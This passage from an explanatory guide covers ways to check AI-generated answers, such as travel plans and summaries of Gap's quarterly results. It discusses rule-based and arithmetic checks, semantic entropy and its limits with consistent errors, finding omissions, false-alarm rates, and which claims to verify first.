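*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a higher score, an F1 of 0.93. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five models the biographies and a list of all the false statements he had found, and asked which ones each biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro did best, reaching the 0.93 with a precision of 99% and a recall of 87.5%. The other four had F1 scores from 0.29 to 0.81.

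The judges only had to match statements to the list of known errors, and Monperrus points out that this method can't find new ones. Gemini 3 Pro's own biography of him contained four false statements. Nobody has such a list for a new travel plan, so the 0.93 is weak evidence of how well a model would check one. In PHANTOM, models compared answers with financial documents instead, so it is a closer guide to how well they would check summaries of company results.

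A checker that compares claims with a source also can't detect any errors in the source itself, such as those on the tour operator's page about the Weldborough hot springs.

### Checks by rule

Some claims are simple enough for an ordinary program to check. US-listed companies have to tag the figures in their quarterly and annual financial statements in a format called XBRL, which gives each number a standard name, a period and a unit. A program can look up Gap's operating income for a particular quarter without interpreting any prose, and detect whether a summary gave the figure for a different quarter. Adjusted figures and forecasts are not part of the official statements, so they usually have no tags, and someone has to check them against the press release.

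Arithmetic is another good test, because many financial figures depend on one another. Gap Inc. reported operating income of $186 million on net sales of $4.04 billion, and its adjusted operating income was $156 million. The two margins are

186 / 4,040 = 4.6%

156 / 4,040 = 3.9%

Bing's summary gave 5.9%, which would need an operating income of

0.059 × 4,040 = $238 million

The 5.9% figure does not appear in Gap's release, so it is neither of the company's own margins. A person then has to decide whether another definition of margin, such as one that adds back only the Yeezy charge, justifies it.

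The same approach shows that something is wrong with Bing's figure for earnings per share. Gap reported net income of $282 million, or $0.77 a share, which implies about 366 million shares. At that share count, Bing's figure of $0.42 would mean net income of about $154 million, far below even the adjusted $260 million.

A rule that checks only numbers would miss the gross margin that Bing labelled wrongly, so the rule has to check each number's label and period too.

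For travel plans, the records include map databases, official timetables and the calendar. A search for the Sacred Canyon of Humantay in a map database should return nothing. A program can also test whether each visit falls within the listed opening hours and whether the plan leaves enough time to reach the next stop. It can catch some errors without a record of the place. For example, a plan for "Monday 5 September 2026" must contain an error, because that date is a Saturday.

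These lookups can support a false detail or miss a real one. An old listing may show the same outdated closing time as the plan, and a small waterfall may exist without being on the map. For opening hours, the operator's own page is usually better evidence than a map listing, and a phone call is better still if the page has no date.

Rules can also reject correct claims. One GauntletScore rule compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections were wrong. Hobbs and Hinson don't explain the mistakes. Rounding is one likely cause, since a strict comparison would reject "about $4 billion" when the source gives $4.04 billion.

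### Measuring disagreement between answers

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone showed that it was guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure that needs no source at all. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to differ. The main tests used ten answers.
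2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "5 p.m." and "It shuts at five in the afternoon" count as one answer. A language model makes this comparison.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula for the third step is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where SE is the semantic entropy, p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works with closed chatbots. In the tests, the two performed about equally well.

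Suppose ten answers about a museum's closing time fall into three groups: five give 5 p.m., three give 6 p.m. and two give 4 p.m. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten matching answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer sets a threshold above which the system warns the user, searches for evidence or declines to answer.

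A high score doesn't show which answer is right. If the museum closes at 6 p.m., the correct answer is in the group of three, and a visitor who relied on the most common answer would still go at the wrong time.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy can also raise a false alarm when it groups answers incorrectly. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers when a model gave both as the launch date of a television service.

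Comparing repeated answers takes more work for longer texts, because a second travel plan may just cover different places. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. With one question per claim, checking a travel plan with 40 claims this way would take 120 extra answers.

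Later results are less encouraging. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and only 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries, where 0.5 is chance. On question answering, asking the model how confident it was worked better than semantic entropy for three of the four models. A trained probe reached 0.74 to 0.81, but no method was best for every task and model.

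These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.79 because the newer study sampled five answers instead of ten, included multiple-choice questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were wrong. Even so, the finding for summaries gives little reason to rely on semantic entropy to check a summary of a company's financial results, especially when the summary can be compared with the release itself.

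### Errors that the model repeats

Suppose an old web page in the context makes a model 97% likely to answer "5 p.m.", when the museum now closes at 6 p.m. The chance that ten answers all give the wrong time is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If they do, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as if all ten had given the correct time. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a 2024 University of Oxford press release: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

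Repeated questions can even mislead people. At Jurilovca, each further false confirmation from ChatGPT would have made the festival seem more certain.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy by sampling 15 further answers to questions that models had got wrong. It detected the errors well when the answers varied, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 when all the answers agreed with the original error. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because these errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little.

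Larger models made far fewer errors that changed when the same question was asked again, but about as many or slightly more that stayed the same. If that trend has continued, semantic entropy, which detects errors by how much the answers vary in meaning, will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

How common such errors are depends on the model and the questions. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. They trained models to vary their answers more, which raised the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.73 to 0.84 for a small Qwen model. Only people who can retrain the model can use this method.

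Errors are harder to detect in long answers. In the data from Chakrabarti, errors that continued a run were nearly four times as numerous as those that began one. Because these later errors have lower semantic entropy, the method was weakest at detecting the most common kind of error.

Asking a different model can help expose errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time. A traveller could therefore catch more errors by asking two chatbots once each than by asking one chatbot twice. But these were science and trivia questions that the models answered from memory. Two chatbots that search the web may find the same false page, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

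### Finding what is missing

Checking claims, applying rules and repeating questions all start from what the answer contains, so none of them can find an omission on its own. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England. The biography is highly accurate and describes how she lost her place in the line of succession, but it omits how she regained it and became queen.

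A score based only on accuracy can reward a model for leaving facts out, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting how many claims the model makes and how often it declines to answer. When Monperrus asked for his own biography, one Qwen model replied only that no widely recognised person had that name. He accepted the reply as true but counted it as "a different kind of failure".

Readers can detect missing facts by listing what the answer needs before they read it. If they read the answer first, they can easily end up judging it only by the topics it covers. The list works best as questions, because a question can lead to items the reader has never heard of. For example, a traveller who lists "visa" will be satisfied with "no visa needed", but the question "What do I need in order to board?" may lead them to the ESTA.

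| Question to write down first | An omission it could reveal |
|---|---|
| What do I need in order to board and to enter the country? | An ESTA |
| Is anything closed, or does it need a permit or booking? | A trail closure |
| How do I get back, and when is the last departure? | The time of the last ropeway |
| Is each profit figure reported or adjusted? | The words "after adjustment" |
| Did any one-off items affect the result? | A gain from selling a building |
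| What does management expect next? | A warning about the coming quarter |

Gap's results show why the question about one-off items matters. A summary could correctly state that Gap earned $0.77 a share but leave out that about $0.31 of this came from a tax benefit. Gap expected fourth-quarter tax expense to cancel out the benefit for the year, so an investor who multiplied $0.77 by four would greatly overestimate its annual earnings.

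A list can also have gaps. For entry rules, the destination government's official page is a better starting point than the traveller's memory. An analyst can reuse the previous quarter's list. A chatbot can also draft the list of questions in a separate conversation, before anyone asks it for the plan, but the list may omit the same things as the plan.

Once there is a list of what an answer must include, a model can do much of the checking, because each item is something specific to look for. Tests such as TREK and FrontierFinance measure omissions this way, using requirements their makers wrote in advance.

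### Why many warnings are false alarms

A detector can have low error rates and still give mostly unhelpful warnings, because most claims in a decent answer are correct. Suppose a plan has 40 claims, of which two are wrong. A detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims will produce, on average,

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 errors caught

38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false alarms

About half of its warnings are therefore wrong. The general formula for the share of warnings that are right is

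q × c / (q × c + (1 − q) × f)

where q is the share of claims that are wrong, c is the share of errors that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. The table shows how much the result depends on q and f. Its last row uses GauntletScore's average rates.

| Wrong claims out of 40 | Errors caught (c) | Correct claims flagged (f) | Errors caught per plan | False alarms per plan | Warnings that are right |
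|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 18.1% | 1.5 | 6.9 | 18% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. Its warnings become less reliable as the plans improve, although nothing about the detector has changed.

The effect is just as clear in real data. The largest part of LLM-AggreFact, drawn mostly from answers that models wrote with documents in their context, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims (about 1,150) but also rejected 15.1% of the supported ones (about 2,280), so only about a third of the claims it rejected were unsupported.

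Such warnings can still save a lot of work. With the detector in the worked example, a traveller would look up about four claims instead of 40, and the detector would miss only one error in every five plans. But Hobbs and Hinson argue that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms, so their system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. In a sample of 2,992 claims, the system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

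### What to check first

Few readers will check all 40 claims. The best ones to check first are those that would cause serious trouble if wrong and are quick to look up, whether or not a detector has flagged them. For example, the time of the last ropeway is worth checking before the description of a café, even if the detector flagged only the description.

For a traveller, a reasonable order is:

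1. Before reading the plan, write down what the trip requires. Check passport, visa and other entry rules on the destination government's website.
2. Check the last departure of any transport that the day depends on, using the operator's timetable for the right date.
3. Confirm that the main stops exist and will be open. Use the operator's or organiser's own page, and call if there isn't one.
4. Check the travel times between stops on a map, with extra time for parking and queues.
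5. Compare the plan with the list from the first step, and look up anything it leaves out.
6. Leave prices, menus and descriptions until last, unless one of them is the reason for the trip.

For an analyst, the order is slightly different, because a wrong document can make every figure wrong:

1. Before reading the summary, write down which results, one-off items and forecasts it should cover.
2. Open the original release or filing, and confirm the company and the period.
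3. Check the forecast and the main profit figures, including whether each is reported or adjusted. If the document contains no such figure, remove it from the summary.
4. Recalculate the margins and growth rates, and check whether amounts are in thousands, millions or billions.
5. Compare the summary with the list from the first step, and add whatever would change an investor's view.
6. Check the remaining figures if the summary is going to other people.
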